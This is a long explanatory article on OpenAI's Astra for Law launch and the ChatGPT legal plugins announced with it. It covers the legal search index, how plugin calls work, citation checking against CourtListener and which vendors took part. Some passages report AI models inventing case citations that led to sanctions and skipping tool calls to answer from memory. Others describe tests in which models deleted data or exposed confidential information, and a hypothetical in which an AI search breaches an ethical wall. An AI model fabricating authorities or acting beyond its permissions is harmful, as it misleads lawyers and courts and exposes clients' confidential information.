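# Legal technology plugins for ChatGPT announced around the launch of Astra for Law

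## Astra for Law and the software lawyers already use

Astra for Law is a version of OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra that the company has configured for legal research, analysis and drafting. OpenAI launched it on 17 September 2026 along with 26 plugins for ChatGPT, add-ons that let the assistant query data in other companies' products. Most connect to research databases, file stores and evidence systems that lawyers already pay for.

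*OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) described the integrations with software companies such as Relativity and Clio as plugins that launched alongside the model and connect ChatGPT to those companies' tools. Reuters, in *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026), reported instead that the new platform would include the integrations. Riley's account fits better with the vendors' announcements, which Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who covers legal technology, collected the day after the launch in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (2026). His list has products for ChatGPT and one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, none of which is a component of Astra for Law.

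### What OpenAI added to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had released the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, two weeks earlier, on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The following week, OpenAI's post for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model.

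OpenAI built Astra for Law around GPT-6 Astra, adding chiefly a legal search index and a set of instructions; as Riley points out, it is not a new model. Thomson Reuters, the publisher that owns both Reuters and the legal research database Westlaw, had taken a different approach a month earlier with Thomson 1.0. According to Reuters, that model builds on open-source technology and is trained on the publisher's own legal research content.

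The index is OpenAI's searchable collection of US legal sources, including court decisions, statutes, regulations and court rules. A model with the index can look up a passage and answer from it, instead of relying only on its training or a web search. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. If a state legislature amended a statute that May, or an appeals court reversed a decision that August, the change would be missing from the model's training data, and the model would need the text from another source. OpenAI adds sources to the index daily. On 200 legal research test questions, the legal version passed the correctness check 54% of the time, against 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone.

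The instructions concern legal analysis and writing. *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* (Taylor, 2026) describes a tool designed to analyse a client's facts, develop arguments from them and identify strong counterarguments. Such instructions usually reach a model as text placed before the user's question. They can change the order in which the model works through a problem and the form of the resulting memo, but they add little legal knowledge.

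Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to keep client information from people not authorised to see it. Sending a client's papers to an outside AI company raises the question of whether the lawyer has met that duty. Riley lists two protections for confidential work. OpenAI offers eligible firms zero data retention on the API, which means it keeps no copy of a prompt or answer after processing the request. By default, it also excludes use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition for large organisations, from human review.

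The retention promise covers the API, but Astra for Law had no API version at launch. A firm that used it in ChatGPT in September therefore had the exclusion from human review and whatever safeguards came with admission to the programme. Reuters says only that the programme includes protections for confidential client work.

Latham & Watkins, a large US law firm, was still working with OpenAI to design a harder set of controls, covering information permissions, client instructions and ethical walls. An ethical wall is a barrier between teams inside a firm. If one team advises a company on a takeover and another acts for a rival bidder's lender, the firm may have to make sure that neither team can open the other's files. An AI system that searches across the whole firm and ignores the wall would breach it by using one team's files to answer the other's questions, even if no document left the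 firm.

### Who could use it

At first, OpenAI gave access only to selected law firms, through a programme called Trusted Access. Their lawyers could use the legal version in ChatGPT and Codex, where it was listed as GPT-6 Astra Law. An API version was to follow, but Riley found neither a date nor a price for it. OpenAI named Harvey and Legora, which sell AI software to law firms, as future customers for the API version. Both would build on Astra for Law inside their own products. A week after the launch, Taylor reported that the tool was available in the United States, with more countries expected soon.

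OpenAI also named five leading corporate law firms that had worked with it on testing and developing legal applications: Sullivan & Cromwell, Ropes & Gray, Cooley, Latham & Watkins and Wachtell Lipton. These firms may not all have Astra for Law, because some of the work ran on ChatGPT Enterprise, where OpenAI engineers worked with individual firms to build tools for them. Sullivan & Cromwell's tool reviews a new agreement against the firm's negotiating playbooks (its written positions on what to accept and what to resist) and selected past deals, then proposes edits.

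Lawyers outside the programme could still use GPT-6 Astra, since the general model was already on sale. Harvey was using it within weeks. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how Harvey has the model draft from court information, law firm documents and case law research. This is much like Astra for Law, which also combines a general model with legal material, except that Harvey supplies the material.

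OpenAI set up a dedicated business for the legal market when it hired a co-founder of Ironclad, a contract software company, as Legal IT Insider reported in *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*.

### Legal research and its vocabulary

A general chatbot gets information from its training text, the open web, and whatever the user pastes or uploads. Much of what a lawyer needs on a working day is in other programs, and the chatbot can't use it until someone fetches it.

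There is no agreed way to sort these programs. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reproduces the five headings Microsoft used for its partners when it released its own legal product in October: legal research, document and matter management, electronic signatures, specialised legal AI, and e-discovery. That list has no heading for time recording, which most US firms need to bill clients. For following the plugins, it is more useful to sort the programs into six kinds by the data they hold: legal research, document management, practice management, e-discovery, contract management and time recording.

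Legal research services such as Westlaw let a lawyer find the law on a question and check that it is still valid. They include primary law, which consists of constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions. US copyright does not protect the text of statutes or judicial opinions, so anyone may copy them, and the nonprofit Free Law Project publishes a large collection of court decisions for free in its CourtListener database. OpenAI's index takes its case law from CourtListener. For a chatbot, getting a complete and current set of these texts is a bigger obstacle than getting the right to use them, because thousands of courts and agencies publish separately, in different formats, every day.

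The rest of a research service is licensed content, which a publisher writes or compiles and sells access to. It includes treatises, practice guides and editorial notes, such as the short summaries that Westlaw's editors attach to each point of law in a decision. Subscribers must log in to read this material, so a chatbot searching the open web can't reach it. Even a better search tool can't provide access unless the publisher has agreed to let the AI company use the material.

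The licensed content that matters most for reliability is probably the citator, a tool that shows whether later decisions have upheld, limited or overruled a case. If an appeals court decides in 2009 that a certain clause in employment contracts is valid, and the state's supreme court holds the opposite in 2021, the 2009 opinion stays online unchanged, with nothing in its text to show that it is no longer good law. A chatbot that finds the opinion and quotes it accurately can still give a wrong answer. To learn that the opinion no longer holds, someone has to gather every later decision that cites it and work out what each court did with it. Publishers have done this for more than a century, first in print and now with a mix of editors and software.

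Litigators also follow dockets. A docket is a court's record of the filings and events in a case, including the complaint, motions, orders and hearing dates. It shows what has happened in a dispute long before the court issues a decision, and most disputes end without one. The docket in a live case can change within hours, so a model can't rely on its training to know what the docket currently contains.

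### Files, evidence, contracts and hours

The other kinds of software hold private data, and here the obstacle is confidentiality more than copyright.

A document management system, such as NetDocuments, stores a law firm's client files and controls who may open them. Each document is filed under a client and a matter (a single case or deal), with its earlier versions and a list of people who have access. The drafts, advice and correspondence in the system have never been public. A partner who wants the indemnity clause that the firm negotiated for a similar buyer three years ago can find it only there, and Sullivan & Cromwell's tool depends on past deals like that one. The permissions are as important as the text, but a folder that a lawyer exports and uploads to a chatbot arrives without them.

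Practice management software, such as Clio, runs the business side of a firm. It keeps track of clients, matters, deadlines, bills and, in many firms, the money the firm holds for clients. A general chatbot can explain how long a defendant in federal court has to answer a complaint, but it cannot identify which of the firm's forty open matters has an answer due on Friday, because that depends on when each defendant was served and on any extension the other side has agreed to.

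Lawyers use e-discovery software, such as Relativity, to collect, search and review electronic evidence for a lawsuit or an investigation. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which for a company may mean years of email and chat messages from dozens of employees. Reviewers mark whether each item is relevant and whether it is privileged. A privileged communication, typically one between lawyer and client, can be withheld from the other side. The reviewers' markings are also data that nobody outside the case has. Court orders often restrict who may see the evidence.

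The evidence in a case can also be too large for the model to read at once. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's input to 922,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 690,000 words, or perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 pages. This is plenty for a contract or a trial transcript, but a large lawsuit can involve millions of documents, so another system has to search them first and pass the relevant part to the model.

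Contract management software stores a company's agreements and moves new ones through drafting, approval and signature. Ironclad sells such a system, mostly to corporate legal departments rather than law firms, though firms that advise those departments work with the same records. Public companies have to file some important contracts with the US securities regulator, and a chatbot may find those on the web. Ordinary supply agreements and software licences are known only to their parties, so a chatbot would need access to the repository to find, for example, which supplier contracts renew automatically before the end of March. For a full answer, it would also need the amendments, which may be in separate files with different names.

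Time recording software logs what each lawyer worked on and for how long. Many US firms bill by the hour, in six-minute units, and lose fees for time they fail to record. Laurel makes this kind of software, and Ambrogi lists a plugin that retrieves its time entries and activities from within ChatGPT. An entry such as "research on possible fraud claim against supplier", beside a client's name, can reveal what the client is planning months before any court filing does.

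## What it means for a legal product to be connected to ChatGPT

The legal industry uses "integration" for almost any way of getting data from one program into another. Legaltech Hub's *Data Integrations and APIs*, a category page in a directory of legal software, groups together APIs, ready-made connectors, integration platforms and standards for AI agents. At the launch of Astra for Law, the word could refer to legal sources in OpenAI's own index, a plugin that queries a vendor's system, or a product that a vendor builds on OpenAI's model. These arrangements differ in who holds the data, who controls access to it and who gets paid, though a lawyer may find the same court decision through any of them.

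### Index, plugin or product built on the model

OpenAI stores the court decisions and statutes in the legal search index on its own systems, decides which customers can search them and collects the payment. A lawyer at a Trusted Access firm can search the decisions that OpenAI took from CourtListener without a CourtListener account.

Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* lists two main ways for a company to get its own copy of CourtListener's data. It can use bulk files, which update slowly, or replication, which keeps a complete copy of the database current. O'Diah's *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener* includes both among the services for institutional and commercial users. The data provider can charge for such a copy, but it is not involved in the searches that the company's customers then run.

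With a plugin, the vendor keeps its database, and ChatGPT sends it a request when a user's question requires it. The vendor's system returns only the results, which enter the ChatGPT conversation, so OpenAI processes them but never holds the whole database. *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin* (Sullivan, 2026) describes such a link between ChatGPT Enterprise and the case evidence that legal teams keep in Everlaw's e-discovery software. The vendor also controls access. At Everlaw, a user's existing permissions determine what the AI tool can reach. The user pays OpenAI for ChatGPT, and also pays the vendor if it charges.

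A vendor that builds on Astra for Law through the API puts OpenAI's model inside its own product. The lawyer logs in to Harvey or Legora, perhaps without ever opening ChatGPT. Harvey's software, for example, gathers the relevant documents, sends them to the model with the question and displays the answer. Harvey decides who can use the product and bills the law firm, and OpenAI bills Harvey for using the model. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported both vendors' views on the general model ten days before the legal version launched.

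One organisation can deal with OpenAI in more than one of these ways. CourtListener is a source for the index and also has a plugin. Harvey and Legora are future customers for the API version, and Ambrogi notes that OpenAI also named them at the launch as plugin vendors, along with iManage and Thomson Reuters. The phrase "integrated with OpenAI" therefore doesn't show whether a company's data is inside Astra for Law, or whether a lawyer would need a separate account to use it.

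### How a plugin call works

Free Law Project, Everlaw and Relativity all connect their systems to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets assistants use outside tools and data sources. The assistant contains a client, which sends requests to a server, a program the vendor runs to answer them. Because every client and server follows the same format, a vendor can write one server for many assistants. Free Law Project, for example, provides a single web address for its server, which works with any AI tool that supports MCP.

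A call from ChatGPT to CourtListener goes roughly as follows:

1. The server sends ChatGPT a list of its tools. A tool is one operation that the server can carry out, such as a search, and its entry gives a name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs.
2. The user signs in to CourtListener and grants ChatGPT access to the account. The sign-in uses OAuth, a common web standard that gives the assistant a credential of its own, so that the user never has to hand over a password.
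3. When the user asks a question, the model compares it with the tool descriptions, picks a tool and writes a request containing the tool's name and the inputs.
4. The server checks the credential and what the account is allowed to do. It then runs the query and returns text, with links to the underlying documents.
5. The model reads the returned text together with the question and writes an answer, or makes another call if it needs more.

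The model performs the third and fifth steps and can make mistakes in both. It may pick the wrong tool or search for the wrong phrase. It may also skip the tool call and answer from its training, which is a reason to look for links in the answer.

The wording of the tool list affects what the model does. Anthropic's *CourtListener*, the same server's entry in the Claude directory, lists 14 tools, including `search`, `extract_citations` and `subscribe_to_docket_alert`. CourtListener's API has many more functions, but O'Diah explains that a separate tool for each would take up too much of the text a model can read at once. Free Law Project therefore built dedicated tools for the most common tasks and two general ones for everything else. With the general tools, the model first looks up which filters a function accepts and then writes the query itself. This saves space but probably leaves more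 room for error on unusual requests.

Even the links depend partly on these descriptions. Gumloop, which makes software for building AI agents, reproduces the search tool's description, which includes a suggestion that the model show results as coloured cards with links that open the case on CourtListener. The server supplies each document's address, but the presentation depends on the model. A lawyer who gets a summary without links can ask for them.

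### Checking the citations in an opposing brief

*Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT* (Dahlberg, 2026) suggests that lawyers use the CourtListener plugin to verify every citation in an incoming brief. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions since then that involve AI-fabricated material. Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

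Suppose a lawyer receives a brief with 40 citations, uploads it to ChatGPT and asks it to check each one against CourtListener. One of them is *Cohen v. California*, 403 U.S. 15. "403 U.S. 15" means that the decision begins on page 15 of volume 403 of the United States Reports, the official series (or "reporter," as lawyers call it) of Supreme Court decisions.

The model picks a citation tool and sends it text from the brief. This does no harm if the other side has filed the brief publicly, but a lawyer who checks an unfiled draft is sending a client's papers to another organisation's server. CourtListener's software finds the citations in the text and standardises them, for example by correcting "US" to "U.S." in "403 US 15". To make that possible, Free Law Project (2024) analysed over 50 million citations and identified every known reporter and its variants. The software then compares each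 citation with the more than 18 million in CourtListener.

The citation lookup behind this check has five possible results, which Free Law Project expresses as standard web status codes:

| Code | What the lookup found | What the lawyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | A matching case | Whether it is the case the brief names, and whether it supports the point |
| 300 | More than one matching case | Which one the brief means |
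| 404 | A valid citation with no match in CourtListener | Whether the case is invented, wrongly cited or missing from the collection |
| 400 | Something that looks like a citation, but to an unknown reporter, such as "33 Umbrella 422" | Whether it is a typing error or an invention |
| 429 | Nothing, because the request went over the limit of 250 citations | The same questions, after another request |

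A brief with 40 citations is well under the limit. If 37 return a match and three do not, the lawyer can check those three first, but a missing match doesn't prove that someone invented the case. Free Law Project is still scanning printed case law to complete its collection, so a real decision may be missing. A wrong digit in the page number would also produce a 404.

A match can also mislead. If a chatbot makes up a case name and attaches the volume and page of another case, the lookup succeeds and returns that other case. To catch the error, someone has to compare the names. ChatGPT can do this and point out a mismatch, because the lookup returns the record of the case it found.

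ChatGPT can also check a brief's quotations by retrieving the opinion from CourtListener and searching it for the quoted words. This can establish that a sentence is in the document, and the link lets the lawyer read it in context. But a brief can quote accurately and still be wrong about the law, because the sentence may be a judge's summary of the losing side's argument, or it may come from a dissent, which is the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result.

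A match also does not show that a decision is still good law. CourtListener's citation network records which later cases cite a decision, and ChatGPT can read those cases, but a list of them is not a citator. Free Law Project was still building its citator in November and testing it on examples of good and bad law compiled with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Hicks recommends using a commercial citator for now. Some other plugins go further than CourtListener's. Descrybe (2026), a legal research company, advertises both quote verification and treatment analysis, which determines how later courts have dealt with a case.

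Even if all 40 cases exist, are described accurately and remain good law, the argument built on them may be poor. Their facts may be too different from those of the current case. The brief may also leave out the decision that hurts it most, and checking its citations won't reveal the omission. Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lookup won't flag these errors because the cited cases are real. Hicks relies on a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch them.

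For firms that have Astra for Law, the plugin is also limited as a check, because Astra's index uses the same source of case law, CourtListener. A lawyer who confirms the index's results with the plugin will catch a case that the model invented, but may miss an error in CourtListener's text, because OpenAI's copy may contain the same error. To catch that error, the lawyer would have to check the court's website or another publisher.

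### Reading and writing

Checking citations only requires reading data, but some plugins can also make changes in the vendor's system. Ambrogi lists one for Intapp Celeste that creates and updates records, and Relativity's integration can set up workspaces, where a legal team organises the evidence for a case.

CourtListener's server is mainly for reading data, but it can also create and delete alerts, which tell a user about new filings in a case or new decisions that match a search. These changes affect only the user's own account, but a lawyer could miss a filing if the model deletes the wrong alert. A developer who connects other software with an API token gives that software the alert tools as well, because the token gives access to everything the account can do through the API. Free Law Project advises developers to guard the token like a password.

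Mistakes are harder to contain when ChatGPT changes records than when it only reads them. A lawyer can check its answer about a document against the source, but if it puts the wrong client's name on a record, colleagues may rely on that record for weeks without knowing that an AI system changed it.

OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra for errors of this general kind, using difficult business scenarios in which a model might delete data, expose confidential information or share a dashboard too widely. Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't show how often Astra still goes wrong. If Sol went wrong in 10% of scenarios, Astra would go wrong in about 1%, and a firm that lets it update thousands of records would still want a person to approve the changes. The test covered computer use, where a model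 works through a program's screens, so the results may not carry over to plugin calls.

A plugin that only reads data today may later do more, because the vendor runs the server and can add tools to it. Anthropic warns users of its directory that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that the tools won't change. A firm that approves a plugin for searching therefore has reason to recheck its tool list periodically.

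### Products that are hard to classify

Most of the announced products are plainly plugins that query a vendor's system. A few are less clear.

LegalZoom sells legal documents and services to consumers and small businesses. Ambrogi describes its plugin as a way to ask LegalZoom questions and discover its resources. A plugin that returned only links to the vendor's public website would still technically be a plugin, because ChatGPT would be calling the vendor's server. But it would provide hardly any data that a web search couldn't find, and it would mainly send customers to the vendor. LegalZoom's plugin may do more, since it also takes questions.

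Courtroom5 is closer to a full product. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* (Ebron, 2026) describes a free app inside ChatGPT that gives litigation guidance to people without a lawyer. The plugin supplies the vendor's own content in the conversation, without needing access to a law firm's files or a licensed database. It is an odd fit for ChatGPT Enterprise, which organisations buy, because someone who has just received an eviction notice is unlikely to have it, though a legal aid office might.

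Other plugins work only for existing customers. Litera, which makes software for law firms, has a plugin that answers questions about a firm's experience, relationships and people, but only for users of its Foundation Cloud product. The connection is still useful to firms that have paid for the data behind it. CourtListener also requires an account, but the account is free and includes limited API access. Paying members get more, depending on their membership tier (Free Law Project, 2026). The number of plugins in ChatGPT's directory is therefore a poor guide to how much legal data any one lawyer can reach through ChatGPT.

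Clio's product, Vincent, brings Clio's legal content and information about a firm's matters into Codex, not ChatGPT. Vincent is a plugin as the term is used here, because Codex queries Clio's system, but it was not a ChatGPT plugin at the launch. OpenAI offers the legal version of its model in both Codex and ChatGPT, so a Trusted Access firm could in principle use Vincent alongside that model.

CourtListener's server worked with other assistants well before September. Whiston (2026), in *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, announced its arrival in Google's legal product on 25 August, and Dahlberg acknowledges that it already worked with any MCP client. ChatGPT users could connect to it too, though Free Law Project's earlier setup guide had them turn on Developer Mode, a setting that allows custom connectors. The current guide omits that step.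 On 17 September, ChatGPT users therefore gained an easier way to add CourtListener, and perhaps heard of it for the first time, but the database and server were the same as before.

Similarly, Descrybe's research tools had been in ChatGPT's App Directory since 2 July, eleven weeks before the company announced a plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise on the day of the launch.

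## Which vendors announced plugins, and how complete the list is

OpenAI counted 26 plugins at the launch of Astra for Law, but it did not answer when Ambrogi asked for the full list. He had found only four vendors in the company's announcement: Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters. After he reported this, other vendors emailed him about their own plugins, and on the morning of 18 September he published a list of twelve more products. He called it incomplete and promised to add others as he learned of them. On 22 September the list still had twelve entries.

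At least two vendors were missing from the list. Courtroom5 had announced its plugin on 17 September. UniCourt, which sells court-record data, announced its plugin on 18 September in a press release on LawNext, Ambrogi's own website. These two bring the total to 18 vendors (4 + 12 + 2).

In the table below, "by 18 September" means Ambrogi had heard of the plugin by then, though the vendor may have announced it earlier. "In directory" means he links to the plugin's page in OpenAI's plugin directory, which suggests customers could already add it.

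| Vendor | Kind of data | Host product | Announced | Live or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Unclear | ChatGPT, if it has a plugin | 17 September, by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Legora | Unclear | ChatGPT, if it has a plugin | 17 September, by OpenAI | Unclear |
| iManage | Law firm documents | ChatGPT Enterprise | 17 September, by OpenAI; 21 September, by iManage | Probably live |
| Thomson Reuters | Matter information from HighQ; CoCounsel Legal | ChatGPT | 17 September | HighQ unclear; CoCounsel Legal in preview |
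| Free Law Project (CourtListener) | Court decisions and filings | ChatGPT, including Enterprise | 17 September | Live |
| DeepJudge | Internal documents | ChatGPT | 17 September | In directory |
| Descrybe | US primary law | ChatGPT; ChatGPT Enterprise | 2 July; 17 September | Live |
| Everlaw | Case evidence | ChatGPT Enterprise | 17 September | Live |
| Intapp (Celeste) | Firms' business records | ChatGPT | By 18 September | In directory |
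| Ironclad | Contracts | ChatGPT | By 18 September | In directory |
| Laurel | Time entries | ChatGPT | By 18 September | In directory |
| LegalZoom | Legal resources for consumers and small businesses | ChatGPT | By 18 September | In directory |
| Litera | A firm's experience, relationships and people | ChatGPT | 17 September | Live, according to the vendor |
| NetDocuments | Law firm documents | ChatGPT | By 18 September | Live, according to the vendor |
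| Relativity | Case data | ChatGPT Enterprise | 17 September, by OpenAI; own release by 18 September | Live, according to the vendor |
| Clio (Vincent) | Legal content and matter information | Codex | 17 September | Live, according to the vendor |
| UniCourt | Court records | ChatGPT | 18 September | Live, according to the vendor |
| Courtroom5 | Guidance for people without a lawyer | ChatGPT, including Enterprise | 17 September | Live |

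The dates for DeepJudge, Relativity and Clio come from Riley's launch-day report, which named all three. OpenAI had therefore probably identified more vendors than the four Ambrogi found. Relativity could have published its own release before the launch, since the only firm evidence of its date is that Ambrogi linked to it on the 18th.

### Eighteen vendors and 26 plugins

If each of these 18 vendors had one plugin and OpenAI's count included all of them, eight plugins would still be missing from this list, and the actual number may be higher.

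Harvey and Legora are the most doubtful entries. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) and Riley both present them as API customers, and Riley doesn't list them among the plugin vendors. Ambrogi gives no details of a plugin from either. Without them, the table has 16 vendors and the number of missing plugins rises to ten.

Clio is doubtful for another reason. OpenAI's 26 plugins were for ChatGPT, but Clio's Vincent plugin runs in Codex. Riley nevertheless lists Clio among the tools connected to ChatGPT. Clio may have had a second, less publicised plugin, or OpenAI may have counted Vincent. That would make some sense, because OpenAI was already bringing ChatGPT and Codex together. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans AI Tools for Finance, Legal in Race With Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI released Codex plugins for banking, sales and other work on 2 June, promised legal features soon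 and planned to build Codex into ChatGPT.

Thomson Reuters may account for more than one plugin. It was bringing information about legal matters into ChatGPT from HighQ, its software for sharing files and managing projects with clients, and previewing a separate connector for CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant for lawyers. If OpenAI counted both, the list is missing one fewer plugin.

Riley counts nine plugins by lawyers and legal engineers separately from the 26. These nine include 47 custom skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. They bring the launch total to 35 plugins, so an unfamiliar legal plugin that appeared in ChatGPT's directory that week may be one of these nine rather than one of the missing vendor products.

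Eight of the vendors in the table are fairly firmly linked to the launch. Riley names five of them: Relativity, Clio, iManage, DeepJudge and Thomson Reuters. Two more, Free Law Project and Everlaw, published a statement from Jason Boehmig, the Ironclad co-founder who now runs OpenAI's legal business, predicting that legal AI will develop around "what makes each firm distinctive". Dahlberg quotes him on building alongside Free Law Project, and Everlaw (2026) quotes the same words with its own name substituted. Legal Futures' *iManage to deliver governed AI-powered knowledge work in ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) also includes the statement, with iManage's name, so OpenAI evidently prepared one text for its launch partners. The eighth vendor is Courtroom5. Ebron (2026) presents its plugin as part of that day's launch and remarks that most of the other products were for law firms and legal technology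 vendors.

For another eight vendors, the evidence is mostly the timing of their announcements or a page in OpenAI's directory. Descrybe and Litera announced their plugins on launch day, and UniCourt announced its plugin a day later. NetDocuments described its plugin in a statement that Ambrogi quotes. Intapp, Ironclad, Laurel and LegalZoom have directory pages, but these don't prove that their products were part of the launch, because ChatGPT had legal apps before September. All eight could well be among the 26. Counting only the other eight vendors, whose links to the launch are firmer, would leave as many as 18 plugins without a confirmed name.

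Several companies outside the table had already connected their products to ChatGPT and could be among the missing names. Trellis, which sells data from state trial courts, released a ChatGPT plugin in August, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Having Already Launched a Claude Connector, Trellis Extends AI Access* (2026). Midpage's *Release* describes a similar connection to the company's case law database, which Claude users had been able to reach since February. Juro, which makes contract software, linked customers' contracts to ChatGPT even earlier, while OpenAI's support for MCP connectors was in beta, according to Legal IT Professionals' *Juro launches first-of-its-kind integration with ChatGPT*. There is no evidence yet that OpenAI included any of these products in its launch.

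### New plugins and re-announced ones

The Legal Engine is the clearest case of a re-announced product. Descrybe (2026) brought it to ChatGPT in July, then announced a plugin with the same name for ChatGPT Enterprise in September. CourtListener's server had also worked with ChatGPT before the launch.

iManage's customers may also have had a connection before the launch. In its release, iManage tells them that they can simply enable the plugin and no longer need to set up a connection by hand. This suggests that some firms could already link the two products if they had the technical staff to do it. An easier set-up can still make a real difference, since a firm's IT department might refuse a custom connection but approve a plugin that OpenAI lists.

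LegalZoom had partnered with OpenAI before September, though it may not have had a plugin by then. LegalZoom's Jeff Stibel told the ABA Journal that people might first ask ChatGPT about a legal problem without knowing that it was a legal one. He wanted LegalZoom to step in once the problem became a legal matter.

Everlaw and Litera both presented their plugins as new on 17 September, and LawFuel's *ChatGPT Just Got Access to the Law Firm Brain* (2026) covered Litera's the same day. The other vendors' histories are less clear, so we can't tell how many of the 26 connections were new. If OpenAI counted CourtListener, as Boehmig's statement suggests, fewer than 26 were new.

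The "ChatGPT Enterprise" label can make an existing product look newer than it is. Free Law Project uses the label in the headline of its announcement but refers only to a ChatGPT plugin in the text. Ebron also uses it in her headline, but her instructions start at ChatGPT's ordinary website and never mention an Enterprise account. Someone facing eviction could therefore probably use Courtroom5's app without belonging to an organisation that pays for Enterprise, and would not need a Courtroom5 account.

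From 17 November, every ChatGPT Enterprise customer could request access to Astra for Law, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Before then, OpenAI chose which firms could use it.

### Whether iManage's plugin has shipped

iManage's headline on 21 September was that it was "to deliver" work in ChatGPT Enterprise, which sounds like a promise. The rest of the release is in the present tense and tells customers how to start, but it gives no availability date. Everlaw was more direct four days earlier, when it stated that its plugin was "available now".

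On 25 September, *iManage partners with ChatGPT to secure legal document workflows* (Taylor, 2026) described the iManage plugin as already available to customers. The article closely follows the company's release, including its examples of reviewing an agreement or a draft brief, so it adds little independent confirmation. Riley had earlier listed iManage among the plugins that launched on 17 September. The plugin was probably live by late September, but none of the reports describes a law firm using it.

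### How far to trust the announcements

Nearly everything known about these plugins comes from the companies that sell them. Ambrogi uses the vendors' own words for five of his twelve entries and does not claim to have tested any of the products. To his credit, he declines to treat the list as complete, and he is open about OpenAI's silence.

LawNext also earns money from the industry it covers. Chamelio, PracticePanther, Briefpoint and VXT, all legal software companies, had advertisements beside Ambrogi's article. None of them is on his list, so there is no sign that advertising bought a place. A more practical problem is that LawNext publishes vendors' press releases next to its journalism, including releases from Descrybe, UniCourt and iManage that month. In his Descrybe entry, Ambrogi refers readers to one of these releases for more detail.

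Three publications in three countries covered the iManage announcement, all relying largely on iManage, so one company's statement can look like several reports. LawNext published the release, as did Legal Futures, a British site that labels it as news supplied by one of its associates. Lawyers Weekly, an Australian publication, then ran Taylor's article.

Vendors' statements are still reasonable evidence that a plugin exists and when they announced it, because customers told to switch on a missing plugin would complain within hours. Some claims are also easy to check. Free Law Project links directly to its plugin inside ChatGPT, and Ebron gives step-by-step instructions for finding Courtroom5's app. The announcements are much weaker evidence of how well the products work. Everlaw, for example, promises that its plugin can trace every answer in an early case assessment back to the source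 documents. To test that, a legal team would have to run the plugin on a case whose documents the team already knows and follow the links.

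## Case law, statutes and court dockets that ChatGPT can reach

Lawyers with Astra for Law can search OpenAI's own index of US legal sources. Other ChatGPT users depend on the open web or on research plugins. The plugins vary widely in what they contain, and few can show whether a case is still good law.

### OpenAI's legal search index

The index includes court decisions, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions (rulings by government agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board). Riley reports that it spans more than 230 million URLs.

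A URL is the address of one web page or file, so the count of 230 million URLs is not a count of laws and decisions. A state may put each section of its code on a separate page, and the same opinion may appear on a court's website and in CourtListener. The index is large, but a lawyer can't tell from the count whether it includes a particular Nevada regulation.

CourtListener supplies over 99.9% of published precedential case law. A precedential decision can bind later courts, and "published" means that the court chose to issue the decision as an addition to the body of law.

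The 99.9% figure doesn't cover unpublished opinions, which have made up more than 80% of federal appeals court opinions in recent years. The courts still post these opinions online, and lawyers may cite the ones issued since 2007. They don't bind later courts, but judges can still find them persuasive. The only rulings on a narrow question, such as how an appeals court reads an unusual exclusion in an insurance policy, may all be unpublished. CourtListener also collects many unpublished opinions, so the index may well contain them.

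The figure also excludes most rulings by trial judges. A trial judge decides whether to dismiss a claim, exclude an expert witness or make a company hand over its emails, usually in an order that affects only that case. A judge's earlier orders are often a litigator's best guide to how that judge will rule. Many state trial judges give their reasons orally, so databases may have no written opinion to collect.

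### What OpenAI's test measured

Astra for Law passed OpenAI's correctness check 54.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone. Both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort on 200 questions from the private validation set of the Legal Research Bench, a benchmark by Vals AI, which evaluates AI models. Because the questions are private, they are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

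The gap is 15.3 percentage points, a gain of about 40% over the general model's score of 38.7%. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more impressive, and neither gives the share of answers that still failed. That share dropped from 61.3% to 46.0%, or by a quarter.

Astra for Law failed 92 of the 200 questions (46%). A lawyer who asked it questions of this difficulty would get an answer that failed the check nearly half the time, with no warning about which answers had failed. Some of the failures may be less serious than they sound, because the benchmark rewards finding the right authority and the right passage inside it, as Riley explains. An answer could therefore reach the correct conclusion and still lose the point by relying on a weaker case.

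With only 200 questions, chance also affects the result. The 95% margin of error for the gap is roughly ten points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from six to 25 points and is very unlikely to be zero. OpenAI probably averaged several runs, because 38.7% of 200 is 77.4 questions, and a single run marked pass or fail would give a whole number.

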